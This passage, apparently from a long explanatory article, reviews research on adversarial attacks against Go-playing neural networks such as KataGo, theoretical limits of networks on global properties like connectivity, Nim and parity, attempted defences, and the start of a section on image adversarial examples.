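If convolution causes the weakness, a different type of network should avoid it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a kind of network first used for images. Theirs divides the board into patches of 2 by 2 points. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each patch draw on any other, so information can cross the board in a single step.

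The network had 16 layers and learned only from games that transformers had played against themselves. It was slower to train than a convolutional network and weaker for the same amount of computation. Still, the researchers estimate that with 32,768 visits per move it played just below the highest rating a person had ever reached, and with 65,536 it played above that rating.

The transformer also won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying a complicated corner opening called the Flying Dagger. According to the project page *Vision transformer*, KataGo's developers had fixed a similar weakness by manually adding positions from this opening to its training, but the transformer had not trained on them.

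The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the transformer, using 409 V100 GPU days, and it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. In one game on the project page, the transformer completed the ring on move 248, could no longer save it after move 283 and lost it on move 335. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten KataGo by hand, also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack.

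For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with similar self-play settings. It was also highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so the weakness that adversary exploited is not unique to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable to the original adversary early in training, and more so as they grew stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust.

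The transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13-by-13 board, and at 512 visits it misjudged a ring that the researchers had constructed on an 11-by-11 board. Rings are shorter on small boards, so the transformer should do much better there if the problem is that 16 layers are too few to analyse a large ring. The researchers doubt that a few extra layers would help, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would.

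The experiment by Tseng and colleagues shows that a network can have this weakness without convolution. They conclude that convolution is not the cause, but it might still make the weakness worse or make loops harder to learn. A transformer can look across the board but doesn't have to, so it can also learn to pass running totals between neighbouring patches. Wu had said before this experiment that a transformer could turn out to have the weakness or not.

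### Combining convolution and attention

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) reports more success with a mixed design called ResTNet, which alternates between convolutional blocks that pick up local patterns and transformer blocks that connect distant parts of the board. The order of the blocks made a large difference to playing strength in tests on a 9-by-9 board. The best mixture, with one transformer block after every two convolutional blocks, won 60.8% of its games against a set of KataGo networks. A purely convolutional network won 54.6%, and a pure transformer won 39.9%.

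For the full-size board, the team trained a ten-block ResTNet and a ten-block convolutional network on a million games between strong human amateurs. They tested both on 24 games in which the cyclic adversary had beaten KataGo. First, they added an output that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to 1 for Black. They measured error as the squared difference between the prediction and the actual result, so a confident wrong answer has an error of 4.

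The average error on the rings was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. The convolutional network's error was above 3.5 in 11 of the 24 games, which means it predicted the wrong answer with near certainty. ResTNet had the lower error in 20 games, but it was still badly wrong in a few.

Each network then played the adversary 30 times from each of the 24 openings, all of which already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against ResTNet. ResTNet did better in every opening, but the attack's success rate against it ranged from 0% in one opening to 50% in another.

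These results suggest that a network's design affects how well it judges loops. They do not show how well ResTNet would resist an adversary trained to beat it, because Ju and colleagues tested it only against the existing adversary. That adversary had also done poorly against Tseng's transformer before training against it.

Ju and colleagues also tested the networks on ladders, another pattern that depends on distant stones. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board. Each side has only one sensible move at a time, and the result depends on what the group runs into, possibly on the far side of the board. Beginners learn to read ladders early, but Go networks often misjudge them. KataGo mostly avoids this problem because ordinary code works out the ladders and gives the network the results. Wang and colleagues point out that developers can do this only for weaknesses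 they already know about.

For the ladder test, Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained a small additional output to predict whether the chased group would escape. The output could succeed only if the frozen network already contained the relevant information. On 166,500 new ladders, half of which ended in escape, its accuracy was 59.15% with the convolutional network and 80.01% with ResTNet, counting uncertain answers as wrong. The improvement suggests that ResTNet is better at using distant information in general, not only at recognising rings.

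### Architecture, self-play or scarce data

Convolution can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as another likely cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may explore too little. They also say the problem could lie in deep learning more generally.

The convolutional network in the ResTNet study is evidence that self-play is not the only cause, because it learned from human games and still misjudged rings with great confidence. But it was much weaker than current versions of KataGo, so it may have lost some of the games for other reasons.

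| Network | Design | Training games | How often the cyclic attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | Mainly convolution | Self-play | 97.3% at 4,096 visits |
| Vision transformer | Attention | Self-play | 78% at 65,536 visits, after further training of the adversary |
| Ten-block comparison network | Convolution | Human | 70.44%, starting from positions with a ring |
| ResTNet | Convolution and attention | Human | 23.91%, starting from positions with a ring |

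The success rates come from different tests, so only the last two are directly comparable. But the weakness appears in networks with and without convolution, and with and without self-play. All four networks probably saw few large loops in training, so a shortage of such examples is the explanation that best fits the results.

The scarcity of loops in the training data probably doesn't fully explain the error. The version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from 2.9 billion rows of training data, according to Tseng and colleagues. If even one row in a million involved a loop that mattered, the network would have trained on thousands of examples, while a person can understand the idea after a few. The network's design and training method probably determine how many examples it needs.

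The causes could also reinforce one another, as a commenter in the discussion with Wu suggested. If a network that cannot recognise loops in general trains against an opponent that builds them in the top left corner, it could learn to avoid loops there without learning why they are dangerous. The opponent would then switch to another corner and the network would adapt again, perhaps forgetting what it learned about the first, so more games would move the weakness around the board without removing it.

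Training a mixed network like ResTNet through self-play and then attacking it with a new adversary would help to separate these explanations. If the new adversary won as often as the earlier one did against the transformer, a better design would not be enough without more examples of loops. If the new adversary failed even after long training, the case for a flaw in the earlier networks' design would be much stronger.

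## Nim, connectivity and other properties of a whole input

Whether a group of stones forms a closed ring is a global property, meaning that no small region of the input is enough to determine it. A ring and a straight row look alike to anyone who can see only two or three neighbouring stones. Whether a drawing is all in one piece and who will win a game of Nim are also global properties.

Neural networks often get global properties right in typical cases and wrong in others. There are three possible explanations, which people often run together:

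- The network cannot represent the property, because no setting of its weights gives the right answer on every input.
- A suitable setting exists, but training does not find it.
- Training finds a shortcut, a simpler rule that gives the right answer in common cases.

A network that cannot represent a property needs a different design. In the other two cases, different training might be enough.

### Perceptrons and connected figures

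*Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) contains the best-known proof that a network cannot represent a global property. A perceptron, an early kind of neural network, runs many simple yes-or-no tests on an image, multiplies each result by a weight and adds up the products. It answers yes if the total is above a threshold θ. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold but not the tests.

Small tests are enough to check some properties of a whole figure, such as convexity. A figure is not convex if it contains two points but not some point on the line between them, so tests of three points each can detect every failure. But Minsky and Papert proved that if each test covers only a small area, no perceptron can correctly classify every figure as connected (in one piece) or not.

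The proof needs only four figures. Each has three long parallel lines, with a short stroke at each end that joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom one. If both strokes go to the same outer line, the other outer line is separate. If one goes to the top and the other to the bottom, the whole figure is connected.

No test is large enough to cover both ends. The total is therefore a sum of three parts: L from tests near the left end, R from tests near the right end, and M from the rest. L and R each depend only on whether the nearby stroke goes to the top (t) or the bottom (b). To classify all four figures correctly, the perceptron would need

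L(t) + R(t) + M ≤ θ and L(b) + R(b) + M ≤ θ for the disconnected figures

L(t) + R(b) + M > θ and L(b) + R(t) + M > θ for the connected figures

The two totals in the first line have the same sum as the two in the second. That sum would have to be both at most 2θ and more than 2θ, which is impossible.

Allowing each test to use a fixed number of points from anywhere in the image does not solve the problem. On a 100-by-100 grid of points whose edges wrap around, some tests would each need to use many hundreds of points.

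A perceptron can tell whether a figure is connected if the figure has no holes, an exception that Doroudi (2025), in *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities*, describes as less well known. It can do this by counting. For a figure made of filled squares on a grid, take the number of squares, subtract the number of pairs that share a side, and add the number of filled two-by-two blocks. The result is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes, so with no holes it equals the number of pieces. A row of 12 squares gives 12 − 11 = 1, but a ring of 12 gives 12 − 12 = 0. Like the running count of liberties that Wu suspected in KataGo, this local sum stops working when the figure contains a loop.

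### What more layers change

Minsky and Papert's theorem applies to a single layer of limited tests. In a network with several layers, later layers can combine the results of earlier ones, and a large enough network can compute any yes-or-no function of a fixed number of bits. The practical question is how large and deep the network has to be.

In a much later online comment, Minsky guessed, without proof, that even a multi-layer network would need about as many layers as an image has points to decide whether the image shows one object or several. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, need far fewer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that the number of layers has to grow only with the logarithm of the input's length.

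Logarithmic depth is enough because the model can repeatedly double the distance it covers. Once it has computed which points are within four steps of each other, it can join two such paths to find those within eight. Starting from one step, ten doublings cover paths of 1,024 steps. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough to decide which points are connected in any network of up to 128 points, and 80 layers for up to 2.1 billion.

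Attention makes such long jumps possible, whereas networks that pass messages only between neighbouring points need many more layers, as *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) points out. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is correct, a transformer with a fixed number of layers will still fail on large enough inputs.

### Nim with heaps of 3, 4 and 5

In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps. Whoever takes the last counter on the board wins.

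A short calculation shows who will win. Write the size of each heap in binary and combine the numbers by exclusive-or, which puts a 1 in every column that contains an odd number of 1s. The result is the nim-sum. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, it is

011 ⊕ 100 ⊕ 101 = 010, or 2

The player to move can win whenever the nim-sum is not zero, by making it zero. Here the only winning move reduces the heap of 3 to 1, since 001 ⊕ 100 ⊕ 101 = 000. Correcting the middle column using another heap would require increasing 4 to 6 or 5 to 7, which the rules don't allow. The opponent's next move must change one heap, so the nim-sum cannot stay at zero. The first player then makes it zero again, and repeats this until no counters remain.

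In Nim with heaps of 1, 4 and 5, the player to move loses against perfect play. Adding or removing one counter in any heap would make the position a win for that player, so someone who knows the exact sizes of two heaps still needs the exact size of the third to tell who is winning.

In *Impartial Games* (2022; a version was published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026), Zhou and Riis tested whether a program could learn Nim through self-play. Like KataGo, the program had a policy head and a value head that guided a search. Its network was an LSTM, which reads an input one symbol at a time and updates a memory. Zhou and Riis chose an LSTM because in theory it can learn to tell exactly whether a count is odd or even.

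The smallest board had five heaps, with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. Larger boards added a heap of 11, and then one of 13. The policy head picked winning moves much more often than chance with five heaps, but hardly more often with seven. The value head's accuracy at telling won positions from lost ones fell from 90% with five heaps to just over 60% with six and about 50% with seven.

A program that always predicted a win for the player to move would match the 90% figure. For any sizes of the other four heaps, only one of the ten possible sizes of the largest heap gives a nim-sum of zero, so one position in ten is lost for the player to move. The policy head's results are better evidence of what the program learned.

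Single positions show how narrow that knowledge was. At the start of the five-heap game, the policy head gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, taking the whole heap of nine. If the heap of seven is reduced to five, the winning move is to take seven from the heap of nine, but the policy head gave 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. The value head correctly rated taking eight as bad, but the search tried the winning move only about nine times in more than 4 million simulations.

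Zhou and Riis call a program a champion if it can win from the normal starting position against any opponent, and an expert if it plays correctly in every legal position. Suppose the board has one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. A program can become a champion by memorising the first move, because afterwards only single counters remain and no choice of move can change the result. To be an expert, it must also find the right move when the heap of two is still there and any number of the single counters have been taken. That move depends on whether the number taken is odd or even.

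Two control experiments tested for the cause of the program's difficulties. In the first, a lookup table with a separate entry for every position replaced the network. On the five-heap board, its policy was about 80% accurate, roughly twice the network's accuracy. In the second, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy was then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training.

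Zhou and Riis conclude that the main obstacle is neural networks' difficulty with odd-or-even problems. The table supports this by showing that self-play produced useful training data on the small board. The changed game is weaker evidence because its best strategy is so simple that almost any learner should find it.

An LSTM can represent the required rule, so the Nim results support the claim that training fails to find it. Self-play may make the rule harder to find, because early games between weak players often give a position the wrong label. Zhou and Riis cite earlier work in which a modest share of wrong labels left a network doing no better than guessing on such problems. They used a small network and did not try to prove that self-play can never master Nim.

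### Parity is possible to compute but hard to learn

The parity problem is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Parity is an extreme case of a global property, since flipping any bit changes the answer. One measure of this is average sensitivity, the number of bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all possible inputs. For parity on n bits, the average sensitivity is n.

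For majority, which asks whether more than half the bits are 1, average sensitivity is only about √n, because a single flip matters only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that the average sensitivity of a function computed by a one-layer transformer cannot grow much faster than this with input length. The layer computes its answer from a fixed number of weighted averages of the input, and one bit in a long input usually has little effect on an average.

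A one-layer transformer therefore cannot represent parity at every length, but two layers are enough. Earlier two-layer designs relied on features that practical transformers lack, but Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer design that works without them. Language models have many more than four layers, so a lack of layers does not explain their trouble with parity.

Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that if a transformer computes parity on long inputs, even a tiny random change to its weights will usually alter many of its answers. Such settings of the weights are therefore isolated points among all possible settings. Training adjusts the weights gradually to lower the loss, so it is unlikely to reach one of them.

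Hahn and Rofin also note that older recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, learn parity easily. This makes it more likely that the noisy labels from self-play, and not just the network, contributed to the failure at Nim.

### When a transformer learns a shortcut for connectivity

Graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them, allow a direct test of whether a network has learned a method or a shortcut. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to predict which pairs of points in a graph are connected by a path. The training graphs had 20 points, and each pair had an 8% chance of a direct link.

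The transformer got almost every new graph of the same kind completely right. The researchers then tested it on two simple kinds of graph with 20 points. One consisted of two separate chains of ten points, and the other of two separate clusters of ten, with every point linked to all the others in its cluster. The transformer got almost none of these graphs completely right.

Lack of depth does not explain the failure. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve every graph in which the shortest path between any two connected points has at most 3^L steps. Each layer can join three known paths end to end, so the reach grows from one step to three to nine. They also proved that the simplified transformer cannot go further if none of its weights are negative, and ordinary two-layer transformers reached the same limit in experiments. The longest path in a chain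 of ten points has nine steps, which is exactly the limit for two layers.

The transformer had learned to rely on how many links each point has. In a typical random graph, points with many links tend to belong to the same large piece, so predicting that two of them are connected usually works. In the two separate clusters, every point has many links, so this prediction is wrong for every pair with one point in each cluster.

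Training graphs with paths too long for the network encourage this shortcut. The correct method cannot connect the ends of such a path, but guessing from the number of links often gives the right answer and so reduces the loss. Graphs that the network can handle discourage the shortcut, because the correct method works on all of them and the shortcut produces errors whenever a graph is in several pieces.

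When Ye and colleagues trained the same transformer only on graphs with paths of up to nine steps, it also solved the separate chains and did better on the separate clusters. In tests with the simplified transformer, a small share of graphs with longer paths in the training data did no harm. Removing too many of the harder graphs hurt performance, because a network trained only on short paths failed on longer ones.

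These results support the claim that the network learned a shortcut even though a correct solution was available. They also suggest that adding hard examples doesn't always help, since examples beyond the network's limit made the shortcut stronger. KataGo's error on rings looks similar, because its evaluations of many positions with rings improved once its training included more of them.

### A language model that confuses atari with near misses

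In Go, a move puts a group in atari if it leaves the group with only one liberty. To recognise this, a player has to identify all the stones in the group and check the points around them. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) tested LoGos, a language model built to recommend and explain Go moves, after training it further on Go terms and commentary.

The researchers built 1,000 pairs of positions that differed only in the location of one stone. In each pair, a certain move gave atari in one position but not in the other. The model labelled both positions correctly in 14.6% of pairs. It labelled the move as atari in about 73% of the positions where it was and about 60% of those where it was not.

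Accuracy also fell as groups got larger:

| Stones in the group | Positions | Correctly labelled atari |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 912 | 69.8% |
| 3 | 322 | 64.9% |
| 4 | 109 | 63.3% |
| 5 or more | 119 | 58.0% |

The gap between the smallest and largest groups is probably real, but the samples are too small to rank the middle two. Every position in the table contains a real atari, so a model that applied the label "atari" more often would score higher even if it were no better at recognizing one.

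The errors were related to the model's choice of moves. In positions where the move no longer gave atari, KataGo estimated the move's chance of winning at about 5% on average, compared with 49% for a better move elsewhere. When the model wrongly labelled the bad move as atari and its own estimates clearly favoured one of the two moves, they favoured the bad move about 91% of the time.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model recognises local signs of a group with few liberties without reliably checking whether exactly one liberty is left. That would be a shortcut. Groups of five stones are probably too small for depth to be the problem. But they tested only one model and did not vary its training, so the results don't rule out that training failed to teach a usable rule.

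### Writing out intermediate steps

All these networks had to evaluate a position or an input in a single pass. A language model can instead write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and use the earlier steps to produce later ones. This can turn a global problem into a series of local ones. To find the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1, it can write the running results 1, 1, 0, 1, each of which depends only on the previous result and the next bit.

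Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied a one-layer transformer learning the parity of some of its input bits. It could learn the task in a single weight update when its training data included the correct intermediate results, but it needed many updates without them. Hahn and Rofin likewise find that the isolated solutions stop being a problem when a transformer can write out its steps.

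Remembering an earlier position can simplify Nim in the same way. *NIM*, an online demonstration based on Riis's later work, compares a model given only the current heaps with one also given the previous position. The first stays near chance, while the second can learn a local rule. If the previous nim-sum was zero, the new one depends only on the heap that just changed. For example, when an opponent reduces a heap from 5 to 4, the nim-sum becomes 101 ⊕ 100 = 001, whatever the other heaps contain. The rule fails if the previous nim-sum was not zero.

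Giving a model extra space to write does not help by itself. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to decide whether two points were on the same loop. Each graph was either one loop of 2n points or two loops of n points. Every point had two links, so counting links could not distinguish the two cases, and any n − 1 links looked the same in both. A model with 10 million weights failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps when n was 7 or more.

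Abbe and colleagues use this example to define how global a problem is, which they measure as the smallest number of input symbols that, together with a count of how often each symbol occurs, gives useful information about the answer. They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing only if this number stays fixed as inputs grow. For a version of the loop problem, they prove under certain assumptions that standard training fails. They also find that it still fails when the model has space to write intermediate steps, unless the model is trained on what to write there.

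The method carries over to longer inputs best when each step builds on a short summary of the previous state, as a running parity does. Models that learned this way on parity problems of up to 30 bits could solve problems of 50 to 55 bits. That is a clear improvement, but a model that had fully learned the rule for updating a running parity would have no such limit, because the rule is the same at every length.

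## Attempts to train the weakness out of KataGo

If KataGo misjudges loops partly because its training included few of them, training it on more should help. Its developers began doing this in December 2022, soon after the cyclic attack became public. Tseng and colleagues later attacked the retrained networks, and also trained their own defended version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. Both defences worked against the attacks used in training, but new adversaries beat them.

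### Starting games from positions with loops

At first, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. KataGo played both sides, and the results trained its value head to predict which rings of stones survive. Go players online then found more arrangements that KataGo misjudged, and the developers added those too. The share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

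Adversarial training worked well against the original adversary. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack team's project site, KataGo's May 2023 network, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against that adversary. The June 2022 network had lost every game under the same conditions.

The researchers then resumed training the adversary, this time against the May 2023 network. The adversary won 47% of 400 games in which KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing a ring of stones, but the ring now formed in the middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner.

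By December 2023, KataGo had done about three times as much training on loops, but another adversary won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, the developers added positions from those games to its training, which cut the adversary's win rate to 3% against the network of May 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built larger, elongated rings and won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network.

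| KataGo network | Best new adversary at 4,096 visits | With more search by KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | 97.3% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The rise from 47% to 75% does not mean that the defence was making KataGo worse, because the adversaries were trained differently and for different lengths of time. The adversary that made large rings also beat the December 2023 network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits. The adversary trained specifically against that network won only 27%, after almost four times as much additional training. KataGo was therefore already vulnerable to large rings in December 2023, but the earlier adversary had learned to make a different shape.

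Scarce data is a less plausible explanation for the weakness of these later networks. Between the start of the defence and May 2024, KataGo trained on about 1.26 billion new rows of data. If even 0.08% of those rows came from games that started with loops, KataGo trained on about a million of them.

The adversary's stones inside the ring have few liberties and no escape, so KataGo can defeat all these attacks simply by capturing those stones before it loses the ring. Tseng and colleagues think an amateur would do this almost every time. They call a system human-robust if there is no point in its games where a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently do much better, and none of the defended programs meets that standard.

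Pelrine, who had beaten earlier versions by hand, also beat the December 2023 network. One of the new attacks was hard to copy, taking more than 20 attempts at 512 visits and working only when Pelrine's final threat against the ring also threatened a valuable capture elsewhere. The attack with large rings worked on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues' own defence was more aggressive. They started with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until KataGo's win rate stopped improving. They then froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat it.

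KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. In preliminary tests, much less self-play often made KataGo weaker at normal Go, while much more made it slower to learn to defend against the adversary. This method needs more games than starting from chosen positions, but it doesn't require knowing in advance which positions matter.

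KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%, even against opponents that played badly by normal standards. It also kept its earlier defences as it learned new ones, probably because the training data still included games from every earlier round. The final version beat the original adversary and all eight that it had trained against after the first round.

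The ninth adversary, trained against the final version, still won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The adversary's training, including what it inherited from earlier adversaries, used 26% as much computation as the victim's.

All nine adversaries attacked rings, differing mostly in the ring's size and position and in the stones they placed inside it. The second built a very large group inside the ring, while the ninth tended to build a small diamond. A person who knew how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat the others.

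As a further test, the researchers trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. They started it from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use loops. The new adversary still learned to use them, in an unusual way.

This adversary gets KataGo to build a ring that includes bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap one space wide. It is normally a strong shape because if the opponent plays on one of the two empty points in the gap, the owner can connect the pairs by playing on the other. The adversary waits until the ring is almost out of liberties and then threatens to cut a joint. KataGo connects, which fills the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing any of several adversary stones that were one move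 from capture.

The fresh adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train its victim. Another new adversary, trained from the original cyclic one, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

The defended KataGo is still vulnerable when it searches more, because the ninth adversary won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Progress had levelled off in both training runs, but a plateau is weak evidence of safety, since the original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

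The defence weakened KataGo in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final version lost 66% of its games against the undefended network, a gap of about 107 Elo points, though it was still far stronger than any person.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues produced one of the new attacks by training the same early version of the original adversary against the December 2023 network. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones at a bad moment, a strategy that doesn't involve loops. Its training used about 6% as much computation as KataGo's.

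The attack relies on the superko rule, which stops games from going on forever by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier board position. Suppose KataGo has one stone inside an area that the adversary nearly controls, and adds a second stone next to it. The adversary captures both by playing a single stone. KataGo now wants to capture that stone in return, but doing so would leave one KataGo stone exactly where one stood before the exchange. The board would match an earlier position, so the move is illegal. (Some versions of the rule also consider whose turn it is, and would allow it.)

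The adversary arranges the position so that the life of a large group depends on this exchange. While KataGo cannot recapture, the adversary makes a second eye, saving a group that should have died.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project site, describes a typical game. By move 24, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98%. At move 206 it first offers two stones, which does no harm, and it repeats the offer several times. At move 263 the adversary makes an eye at the top of the board, and from then on offering stones there is a serious mistake. KataGo makes that mistake at move 344 and a similar one on the left side at move 366, and loses by 10.5 points.

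KataGo had trained under superko rules, and one of its inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. The gift would gain nothing without the rule. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the experiments, Wu's best guess was that the network had overgeneralised from similar shapes that are harmless. The superko rule affects the best move in almost no positions. Shapes like the one in the attack occur fairly often in real games, but the moves usually come in a different order and the shape is harmless. When Wu changed the superko rule in the attack positions, the network's predictions stayed the same.

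Search corrects the gift error much more easily than the cyclic one. The bad result comes two or three moves after the gift, so search soon finds it. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture, and the adversary can lengthen that gap. The gift adversary's win rate drops sharply once KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits.

Pelrine's attempts to copy the gift attack fit this explanation. Pelrine won with it when KataGo used one visit per move, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones. The researchers suspect that the attack needs a delicate balance, in which KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't search long enough to find what follows.

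The developers also blocked the gift attack easily by adding positions from it to KataGo's training. The adversary then lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network.

### Why a defence does not cover the next variant

Defending against a fixed attack takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 GPU days to train KataGo and 5,114 to train the adversaries, about 18 times as much. In the first round, KataGo's win rate levelled off after only 14 GPU days. Defending KataGo is difficult because each defence covers so few of the possible attacks.

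Wu's explanation is that positions with loops vary in a huge number of ways. The ring may be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring may be racing an outside group for liberties or only trying to make eyes, and each group can have a different number of liberties. Ten features with three values each would already give 59,049 combinations. Wu suspects that an adversary finds one or two combinations that KataGo misjudges, more or less by chance, and then has little reason to look for others.

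Ordinary races between groups to capture each other vary as much as loops do, so the number of combinations can't be the whole explanation. According to Wu, self-play explores the ordinary races reasonably well, but the network applies too little of what it learns from them to loops. It then has to learn about loops mostly from examples of loops, which are rare. A person can apply the same knowledge of liberties and eyes in both cases.

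The adversaries' results against other networks support Wu's view that many flaws exist at once. The ninth adversary from the nine-round experiment won 36% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, despite never having trained against it. That network and the one from the experiment shared a weakness even though they had trained on different sets of loops.

Old attacks are therefore a poor test of a new defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) found the same problem in other programs that learn by trial and error. It compared 432 combinations of settings for training an attacker against six different defences. The 5% of combinations that did the most damage to each defence overlapped very little with those for the others. An attacker tuned for one defence could make another look much safer than it is.

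### What the defences achieved

Attacks on KataGo did come to require more compute. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU days to train. The adversary that used large rings took 3,671 in total, and it still won less often against the May 2024 network than the original had against the undefended network. Extra search also helped KataGo more than it had before, as the table above shows.

But most of that total went into training an older adversary that the researchers already had. Adapting it to the May 2024 network took only 293 GPU days, less than 1% of the computation used to train KataGo up to that point. The adversary was still improving when they stopped. KataGo keeps its old defences, and attackers can likewise keep and reuse old adversaries.

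The range of successful attacks may also have narrowed. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network formed nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, while the original adversary varied the shape more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the network's training had removed many of the other options. That would explain why Pelrine needed so many attempts to copy this attack.

Wu said in the interview published by Go Magic that adding examples "mostly works okay". KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But Wu considers the general problem unsolved, because some unusual combination of a large enough loop and other complications will still cause an error. Judging most loops correctly may be enough in ordinary games, where large loops rarely matter, but an adversary needs only one type of position that KataGo still gets wrong.

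### KataGo's networks in 2026

KataGo's developers continued to train it on known blind spots through 2025, according to *Extra Networks*, KataGo's page of specially trained versions. *Extra Networks* warns that one network, which competitive users had tuned for strength, might lag behind on these corrections. Another, much smaller network might play badly in unfamiliar positions because its training seems to have focused on beating other strong programs. A user who picks the network with the best results could therefore get a less robust one.

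In April 2026, the project released a larger network and began using it for self-play. KataGo's *About This Run* lists it as the strongest network with a reliable rating. The ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they would not reveal a weakness that all the networks share and none exploits.

Around the end of July 2026, the KataGo project also released transformer-based networks. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reported stronger analysis and "fewer misreads in complicated fights" after switching to them. This report is encouraging, but it describes average-case performance.

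No one appears to have published an adversarial test of either the April network or the new transformers. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built in 2024 was vulnerable to cyclic attacks, so switching to a transformer is not enough reason to expect the new ones to be safe. The new ones may be less vulnerable if they trained on KataGo's collection of loop positions, which the 2024 transformer did not use. A convincing test would require training a new adversary against them, since they might easily beat the existing ones.

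### Remedies that have not been tried

Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find the attacks. Their nine adversaries took an average of 568 GPU days each, so a hundred more would take about 57,000 GPU days, compared with about 41,500 for the entire training of the May 2024 network.

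One suggested approach is to look for ways to generate attacks with less computation. An option is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the numbers inside the network during training and trains it to give the right answer anyway. This avoids having to find a real sequence of moves that produces each error. However, some of these disturbances may not correspond to any position that can occur in Go, so part of the training could be wasted.

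A second proposal is to replace ordinary self-play. Some methods train a program against a population of different strategies, and others aim directly at an equilibrium, where no opponent can exploit the program. Training this way might expose the cyclic attack and remove the weakness without anyone identifying it first.

The third option is to let the program keep learning while people attack it. All the adversaries described here trained against a frozen victim, so they could play as many games as they needed to perfect one trick. A program that updated itself after suspicious losses would be harder to train against. This would protect less against someone like Pelrine, who could learn the trick from published games and needs to win only once.

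## Image classifiers and adversarial examples

Image classifiers showed a gap between average-case and worst-case performance nine years before the cyclic attack on KataGo. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a network labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong label they had chosen. The network received each photograph as a list of numbers for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. A search program adjusted these numbers to lower the network's loss on the wrong label while keeping the change small.

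The researchers altered a range of photographs so that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labeled them "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file and too small for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input altered in this way, so that a model gets it wrong but a person would not.

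Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on different pictures, so the errors were not specific to one network's weights.

### Many small changes that add up

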